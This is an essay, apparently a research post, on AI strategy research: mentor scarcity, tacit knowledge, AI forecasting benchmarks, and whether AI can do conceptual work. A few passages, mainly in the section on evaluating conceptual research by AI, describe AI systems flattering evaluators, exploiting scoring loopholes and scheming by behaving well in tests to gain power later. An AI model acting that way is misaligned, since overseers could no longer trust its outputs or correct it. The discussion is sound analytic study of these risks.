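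A shortage of jobs and managers is a better explanation than a shortage of talent. In 2017 the institute needed to fill four operations posts within a few months, and Flynn called the lack of organisational capacity a second bottleneck. One of Flynn's reviewers noticed that the two bottlenecks were connected, since the field urgently needed new institutions but it was unclear which ones to build until researchers had answered more of the basic questions. The low acceptance rates fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a talent shortage. The summer fellowship accepted 9% of applicants in 2020, nearly twice the rate of the two-year programme, presumably because six weeks of supervision cost much less than two years of salary.

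Mentors are particularly scarce because the people best able to teach research are usually the best able to do it. Cotton-Barratt thought it would be hard for anyone to spend more than half their time mentoring, and expected demand for mentors to stay fairly high for at least a decade. This scarcity can slow a field's growth. As a rough example, if each mentor trains one person every two years, 30% of trainees become mentors, and no mentors leave, the number of mentors takes more than five years to double. If a tenth of mentors leave in each two-year period, doubling takes between seven and eight years.

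The rate would rise if one mentor could teach twenty people at once, as a statistics lecturer can. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason this may not work. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to say how. He had argued earlier that scientists learn much of their craft as apprentices, by watching someone follow rules that neither of them could state.

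In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using only written instructions. Those that succeeded had personal contact with someone who had already built the laser, and learning from a go-between who had not built one did not help. Even people with the right contacts sometimes failed.

Much of strategic judgement is probably tacit. Cotton-Barratt thought that one of a research mentor's main skills was passing on intuitions about what is important to work on, and he described mentoring as more like a thousand small things than one or two large ones. He was also reluctant to write down the full reasoning behind the scholars' programme, because an explicit version can easily be "dumber than your real internal sense of it". If that is true of one programme, it is probably also true of judgements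 about how the world will respond to advanced AI.

The mentoring in the summer fellowship invites a worrying comparison with Collins's go-betweens. According to the *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, each fellow had one mentor by default. Some mentors were experienced researchers from several organisations, but others were research scholars who were still learning to do this work.

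However, the physicists could test what they had learned in a way that strategists can't. A laser either fires or it doesn't, so a visitor who picked up the wrong habits would find out on returning home. Someone who spends two years with admired strategists may absorb their good judgement, their mistakes or only their way of talking, and will have trouble telling which. Nanda thought the lack of feedback made strategists' judgement unreliable, and it therefore also makes that judgement hard to teach. The mathematician among the scholars had freedom, colleagues and advisers at the institute, but still had no equivalent of a proof for checking ideas.

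Collins later distinguished two kinds of tacit knowledge. People can acquire the first kind only by living in a community. Experts could write down the second kind but haven't, often because they don't realise what a beginner needs to be told. Some of the skill in disentanglement is clearly of the second kind, since Leung could describe a useful product and Karnofsky could write out a procedure. A good textbook might therefore save mentors a lot of time, even if it could not replace them.

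It is harder to assess whether aptitude for this work is rare. The record fits the idea that few people can do it well, but it would look much the same if many people could learn and there were too few jobs, mentors and clear tests of success. Separating these explanations would require training a large group well and seeing how many still failed. Nobody has done this, so an organisation that rejects people for lack of talent is relying heavily on its own judgement.

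### Is the work too far from decisions?

The commenter who doubted that researchers at Convergence would find many new crucial considerations blamed where strategy research is done. The commenter thought that useful strategic work is more like executives debating their company's plans than like Newton discovering the laws of mechanics. On this view, it depends on knowing a particular organisation and having to make decisions, so even talented researchers will rarely produce it from a distance. The commenter also expected that, if strategy research were still very valuable, people could point to more specific results from the previous five years of work at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

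Some evidence supports this view. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their long reports because they had grants to decide on, and METR learned how fast AI research was accelerating by working inside Anthropic. During the pandemic, research scholars advised the Czech and British governments, which needed answers within days and could soon see how infections changed. One scholar who had fewer outside contacts noticed that the institute gave people little incentive to seek them.

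But one defender of strategy research replied that, besides being close to decisions, executives can judge their plans by profit, while groups trying to reduce existential risk have no such measure. Decision-makers also inherit a list of options. Bostrom was far from any AI laboratory when he wrote *Superintelligence*, and executives deciding on next year's products had little reason to ask whether an AI could escape human control. Distance seems to help people notice neglected questions but make it harder to choose between detailed plans, so a researcher may need to spend time both near decisions and away from them.

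### An hour of training that works

Teaching has improved forecasting, where people learn whether they were right. The Good Judgment Project taught forecasters, in less than an hour, to start from base rates, average several estimates, look for opposing views and watch for common biases. Chang and colleagues credited this training with a 6% to 11% gain in accuracy. The benefit recurred in each of the tournament's four years.

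The improvement is modest. Suppose an untrained forecaster has a Brier score of 0.20, equivalent to always giving the correct answer a probability of about 55%. Training would lower the score to between 0.178 and 0.188, equivalent to a probability of about 57% or 58%. This is still remarkable for an hour of training, and an organisation can give the same lesson to thousands of people without finding thousands of mentors.

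The researchers assigned training at random and could score the results, so they could discard what did not work. In the first year they tried teaching people to think through scenarios, and dropped it when training in probability did better. The managers of the scholars' programme had no comparable way to learn whether six-week projects helped more than advisory boards.

The lesson does not teach people to find or clarify questions, but some of those skills may be teachable in the same way. A teacher could ask students who have and haven't taken a course to separate the meanings of a confused question, or to find the crux of the disagreement between two essays. Several experienced people could then grade the answers without knowing who had taken the course. If the graders agreed with one another, the scores would show whether the course helped.

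Fellowships could run a similar experiment with their own applicants. In 2020 the summer fellowship interviewed about 50 people for its 27 places. A programme of that size could accept the ten strongest candidates, reject the ten weakest and fill the other 17 places by lottery from the remaining 30. A year later, graders could compare work by the winners and losers of the lottery. One round would detect only a very large effect, but organisers could combine results from several rounds. The graders could judge who had divided up a question more usefully, but not whose conclusions about 2050 were right.

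## How much of this work can AI systems do?

Good strategists and mentors are scarce, so it would help if AI systems could do part of the work. The work includes searching the literature, building models, making forecasts, criticising arguments, proposing new concepts and choosing questions. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least over weeks or months. They seem much less reliable at proposing new concepts and choosing questions, which are the core of disentanglement.

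### Forecasting against the best people

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. It generates some questions automatically from data series, such as share prices and records of armed conflict. It takes others from prediction markets and similar sites, and these often concern one-off events that past data do little to help predict.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 on an adjusted Brier score. AI had improved by 0.015 in the year to October 2025, and at that rate would reach parity in about November 2026. Parity probably came a few months earlier than that. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically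 indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

"Indistinguishable" means only that the test did not detect a difference in accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the other two companies' systems, the figure is about 15%, so the superforecasters may still be slightly more accurate than those systems.

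The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

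Forecasters can see the current market price when they answer a market question. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, found that none of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test reliably beat that price, and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Copying the price would have scored about as well as either, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

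A contest against people who are forecasting at the same time avoids the problem of the old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs one between its professional forecasters and AI "bots", and 173 bots entered the spring 2026 round. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the bot team against the professionals, where zero means that the two sides did equally well:

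| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. The best individuals are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot, but people took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the ten best bots.

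In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew this claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because AI had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. By then AI held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament. De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had estimated in July that the very best people were still slightly ahead and would lose their lead in about six months.

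Much of what these systems do is literature search. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent material and discards anything outdated or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning before giving a final probability. The good scores are therefore indirect evidence that AI can find and condense the material a forecaster needs. They don't show whether AI would notice if a review of the deterrence literature left out a whole school of thought, because no question in the tournament depends on that.

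### A tournament for business judgement

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models on a task closer to strategy. It used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. Each model saw every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons (30 × 29), and predicted which project would raise more. The researchers combined each model's predictions into a full ranking and checked it against the money each project eventually raised. They gave the same task to 346 managers, and three investors with business degrees ranked the projects under supervision.

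The human rankings had correlations of between 0.04 and 0.45 with the actual ranking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 and put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best person. Neither combinations of several forecasters nor teams of people and models did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

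This is good evidence that AI can weigh many weak signals about an uncertain outcome. But the researchers had already chosen the 30 options and the measure of success, and the results were known when fundraising closed. Flynn's question about open AI research has no given options, measure of success or date when the answer will be known. Choosing between projects also depends on guessing what ordinary buyers will like, and language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about that.

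### Forecasts that a strategist could use

Strategists usually want to know what would happen if someone took a particular action, for example if governments set up a joint AI project. Alexander reports that around late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but expected the weakness to fade gradually. The institute is preparing a better test.

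Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because governments are more likely to act when the situation already looks dangerous, so a bad outcome forecast after they act may partly reflect that danger. Specifying more circumstances in the question can correct for this, but ten yes-or-no circumstances have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and no human panel will answer that many questions carefully. An AI system can be run on all of them, though it costs more. At least one company already tries something similar, but no study has shown how well it works.

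Researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to study the problem. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real election. If AI can tell causes from coincidences in the game, there is some reason to trust it elsewhere. However, somebody still has to think of the ten circumstances, and if the list leaves out the important one, the answers for all 1,024 combinations will be precise but useless.

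Like superforecasters, AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, the subject that AI strategists care about most. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. An AI forecaster that has just caught up with superforecasters may therefore be poor at predicting when AI will be able to do strategy.

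### Criticism, concepts and the choice of questions

There is much less evidence on conceptual work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that frontier AI systems were decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and helpful for thinking through conceptual questions. This is one experienced user's impression of models that are now old.

METR's tests were less encouraging, since AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both observations could be true, because a model may write a competent objection to almost any argument without being able to tell which objection is fatal, which is what a strategist needs to know.

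*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. In the researchers' first tests, agents built on frontier models tried to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the results. Rejection alone would be weak evidence, because leading AI conferences reject most human papers too, but these papers were evidently not close to acceptance. Kapoor and colleagues have argued for years that AI will change society more slowly than its developers expect, so the finding fits their existing view. They intend to repeat the tests with newer models, which will show whether the gap is growing.

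Choosing questions is probably even harder to hand over to AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, counts steering a body of research among the "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Whoever steers must decide whether each line of work is worth pursuing and whether the whole collection is broad enough. The useless evaluations that AI models designed for METR's staff are another bad sign, because designing an evaluation largely means deciding what to ask.

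Building models falls between these extremes. Running the code can expose a bug like the one in the first *AI 2027* model, but it cannot show whether that model's growth curve was a reasonable assumption.

### Why proofs and code improved first

By October 2026, AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow and hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. A few weeks later, Kapoor and colleagues reported that experts had rejected research papers written by AI systems. AI did better in mathematics mainly because a computer can check a formal proof.

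A checker helps in two ways. During training, a developer can have a model attempt a huge number of problems and adjust it towards whatever passed, without paying anyone to read the attempts. This also works for code, which either passes its tests or fails them. After training, a checker can make a method useful even if it nearly always fails. If one attempt in 1,000 yields a valid proof, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one, and the checker will find it. Without a checker, somebody would have to pick out about five good answers from 5,000 that may all look plausible.

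Forecasts are an intermediate case because they can't be checked when they are made but can be checked later. Developers can test a new model on thousands of events that happened after its training data ended. They have no comparable set of known answers for questions like whether openness calms an arms race.

Mathematicians had also taken the famous problems through the stage Simon described, in which a problem is prepared for solving. They had spent decades deciding exactly what a solution to the fluid equations would have to show. The autumn's results are therefore strong evidence that AI can answer very hard questions once they are precise, but much weaker evidence that it can make a vague question precise.

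New proofs by AI systems are still some evidence that the systems can invent concepts, because finding a new proof often requires new ideas. Earlier results of this kind had persuaded de Neufville by August that language models can produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. A model may be able to invent concepts before anyone has a reliable way to make it do so.

### How could anyone evaluate conceptual research by AI?

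Carlsmith analyses this problem for research on AI alignment, and the analysis applies to strategy with little change. It divides research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge the work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a precise measurement improved | Making a model better at predicting text |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematical checks | Physics, biology, much alignment research |
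| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Philosophy, futurism, some political debate |

The division depends on how research is evaluated, not on how much imagination it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test it, so it does not count as conceptual research here. Disentanglement research nearly always counts as conceptual. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual research, since their disagreements about it are widespread and last a very long time.

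If evaluation is weak, training can go wrong even when the AI has no hidden aims. The AI may learn to tell evaluators what they already believe, or to exploit a loophole in how they score answers. Sometimes the evaluators will not know how to judge the output.

People can judge a piece of work by its content or by the process that produced it. A reader can check a textbook on string theory by following its arguments, or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. Most evaluation mixes the two. We trust a colleague's report partly because we have reason to believe they were trying to get the answer right, and we have less reason to believe this of an AI system.

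AI can help judge output. Evaluators can split a long argument into small steps and have a model check each one, or have two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that these techniques can be extended indefinitely. A large team of untrained online workers probably could not evaluate new research in string theory, however well the AI debaters explained it.

Researchers can judge the process by studying how a model's behaviour carries over from one task to another. Suppose they can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They can train a model on the first level and test it on the second, which gives some indication of how far to trust it on the third. This fails if the model is scheming, meaning that it deliberately behaves well in tests to gain power later.

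Carlsmith's main proposal is to automate experimental research first, because people can evaluate that fairly well, and then to use a great deal of it to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. Some of the experiments would be straightforward:

- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people to find them.
- Withhold recent results from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from another field can use the model to reproduce them.
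- Train a model only on text from before a certain date and have it forecast what came next.
- Simulate a simple civilisation, have AI systems predict its future or recommend policies for it, and run the simulation to find out who was right.

The proposal is sensible, and the experiment with planted mistakes would suit strategy particularly well. Its weak point is the last step, from the test to the real task. People can only plant mistakes they already know how to make, but the most important mistakes in strategy are often omissions that nobody involved has noticed. Carlsmith also points out that academic philosophers largely agree about which work is good even when they disagree about the answers, so models could at least learn from that. The few full-time strategists have little comparable agreement.

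Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI able to do top-quality alignment research without first making major conceptual advances themselves. One danger is that companies, which have strong commercial reasons to automate AI development itself, may not build AI that can do reliable conceptual work until late in an intelligence explosion, when little time remains to use it. Carlsmith's later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, explains why that ability is important.

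### Which questions can wait?

Some AI strategists argue that today's researchers should concentrate on decisions that people will have to make before AI can do much more, and better, strategy research. They reason that there are more open questions than researchers have time for, and that AI will at some point multiply the world's capacity for answering them. Work done now on a question that nobody needs to settle before then may be worth a hundredth of what it seems to be worth. They place the cutoff shortly after research capacity reaches 100 times its present level. They guess that this is about five years away, but allow for anything from 18 months to 15 years.

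On this view, people should work now on what the first large effects of AI will be, which of society's checks and balances will stop working, which early choices will be hard to reverse, and what to automate first. They can postpone questions about how to divide distant galaxies, legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents, and the exact terms of bargains with AI systems. Quick first answers to the postponed questions are still worthwhile, in case help from AI never comes.

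Basic concepts are worth clarifying now, even though they are seldom urgent. AI may learn to do research within an existing set of concepts before it can devise better ones. If so, the concepts people clarify today will shape much of the research AI does later. This favours disentanglement over most other strategy research, though one sceptic replied that foundational work is also the slowest and the hardest to evaluate.

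A more general reply accepts the logic but not the confidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does over 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it does nothing appreciable. If a month of work on the question today would be worth *V* without any AI help, and at most a hundredth of *V* with it, the expected value is no more than

0.5 × *V* + 0.5 × 0.01*V* = 0.505*V*.

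The prospect of AI help roughly halves the value of the work, but one question is often more than twice as valuable as another, so a researcher with an excellent idea about a distant problem should still pursue it. If the chance of help were 90%, the value would fall to about 0.11*V*, which would rule out most such work.

The same reasoning suggests how to divide a whole field's effort. If doubling the months already spent on a question halves the value of the next month, researchers should give each question effort in proportion to the chance that AI will not answer it first. For example, suppose three equally important questions have a 0%, 50% and 90% chance of being answered by AI in time, and researchers have 160 months to divide among them. The questions should get 100, 50 and 10 months respectively, so more than a third of the effort would still go to questions that AI may well answer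 later.

Defenders of postponement accepted this arithmetic but disputed the inputs. They argued that work on a distant question matters mainly in futures where AI help fails to arrive, so researchers should picture those futures in detail and ask how much influence they would have there. Researchers might do more good by making timely help more likely. The defenders also thought a probability above 90% is often justified. In their example, someone living before the Industrial Revolution could have been confident that people would think much harder about space travel before anyone reached the Moon.

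The critic still found 90% hard to reach, for practical reasons. Outsiders may not have access to the best systems. A new idea can take years to win support, so its authors must have it long before the decision. AI may also become excellent at engineering well before it is good at philosophy.

The recent evidence supports that last worry. AI systems have improved fastest on tasks where they can check their answers, while a dangerous technology could arrive through engineering alone. The results of autumn 2026 are a reason to postpone less of the conceptual work than of the forecasting. A strategist could postpone a great deal more if AI's abilities were expected to improve together. Some preparations also take time however clever the planners are. A network to detect new diseases, for example, needs equipment and trained staff, so the decision whether to build one should be made well before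 the threat is close.

### Convincing mistakes

Anyone who postpones a question also assumes that people will recognise a good answer from an AI system. Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated alignment research could produce compelling but badly misleading safety assessments, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Where human judgement is consistently wrong in the same direction, the research will contain errors that people consistently miss.

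Suppose AI systems write 1,000 arguments about how to prevent an arms race, and 100 of them are sound. If reviewers accept 80% of the sound arguments and 20% of the unsound ones, they will accept 80 sound arguments and 180 unsound ones. If the systems become more persuasive and reviewers accept 40% of the unsound arguments, that 180 will rise to 360. A proof checker that never passes an invalid proof would accept none of the unsound arguments.

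In the first case, adding a second reviewer who made different mistakes would help a lot, leaving 64 sound arguments and 36 unsound ones, while one with the same blind spots would remove nothing. Shared blind spots are a particular danger for strategists, who tend to read the same things and talk to one another, and for AI reviewers trained on those strategists' approval.

People who have done some of the work are better able to notice such mistakes, just as it is easier to hire for a job you have done. That is a reason to spend some time even on questions that could wait. People with this experience could also build the kind of test Carlsmith suggests. It would need flaws similar to the one titotal found in the growth curve behind *AI 2027*, which many readers missed before an outsider examined the code. The flaws would have to be unpublished, because a model may remember a public critique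 like titotal's.
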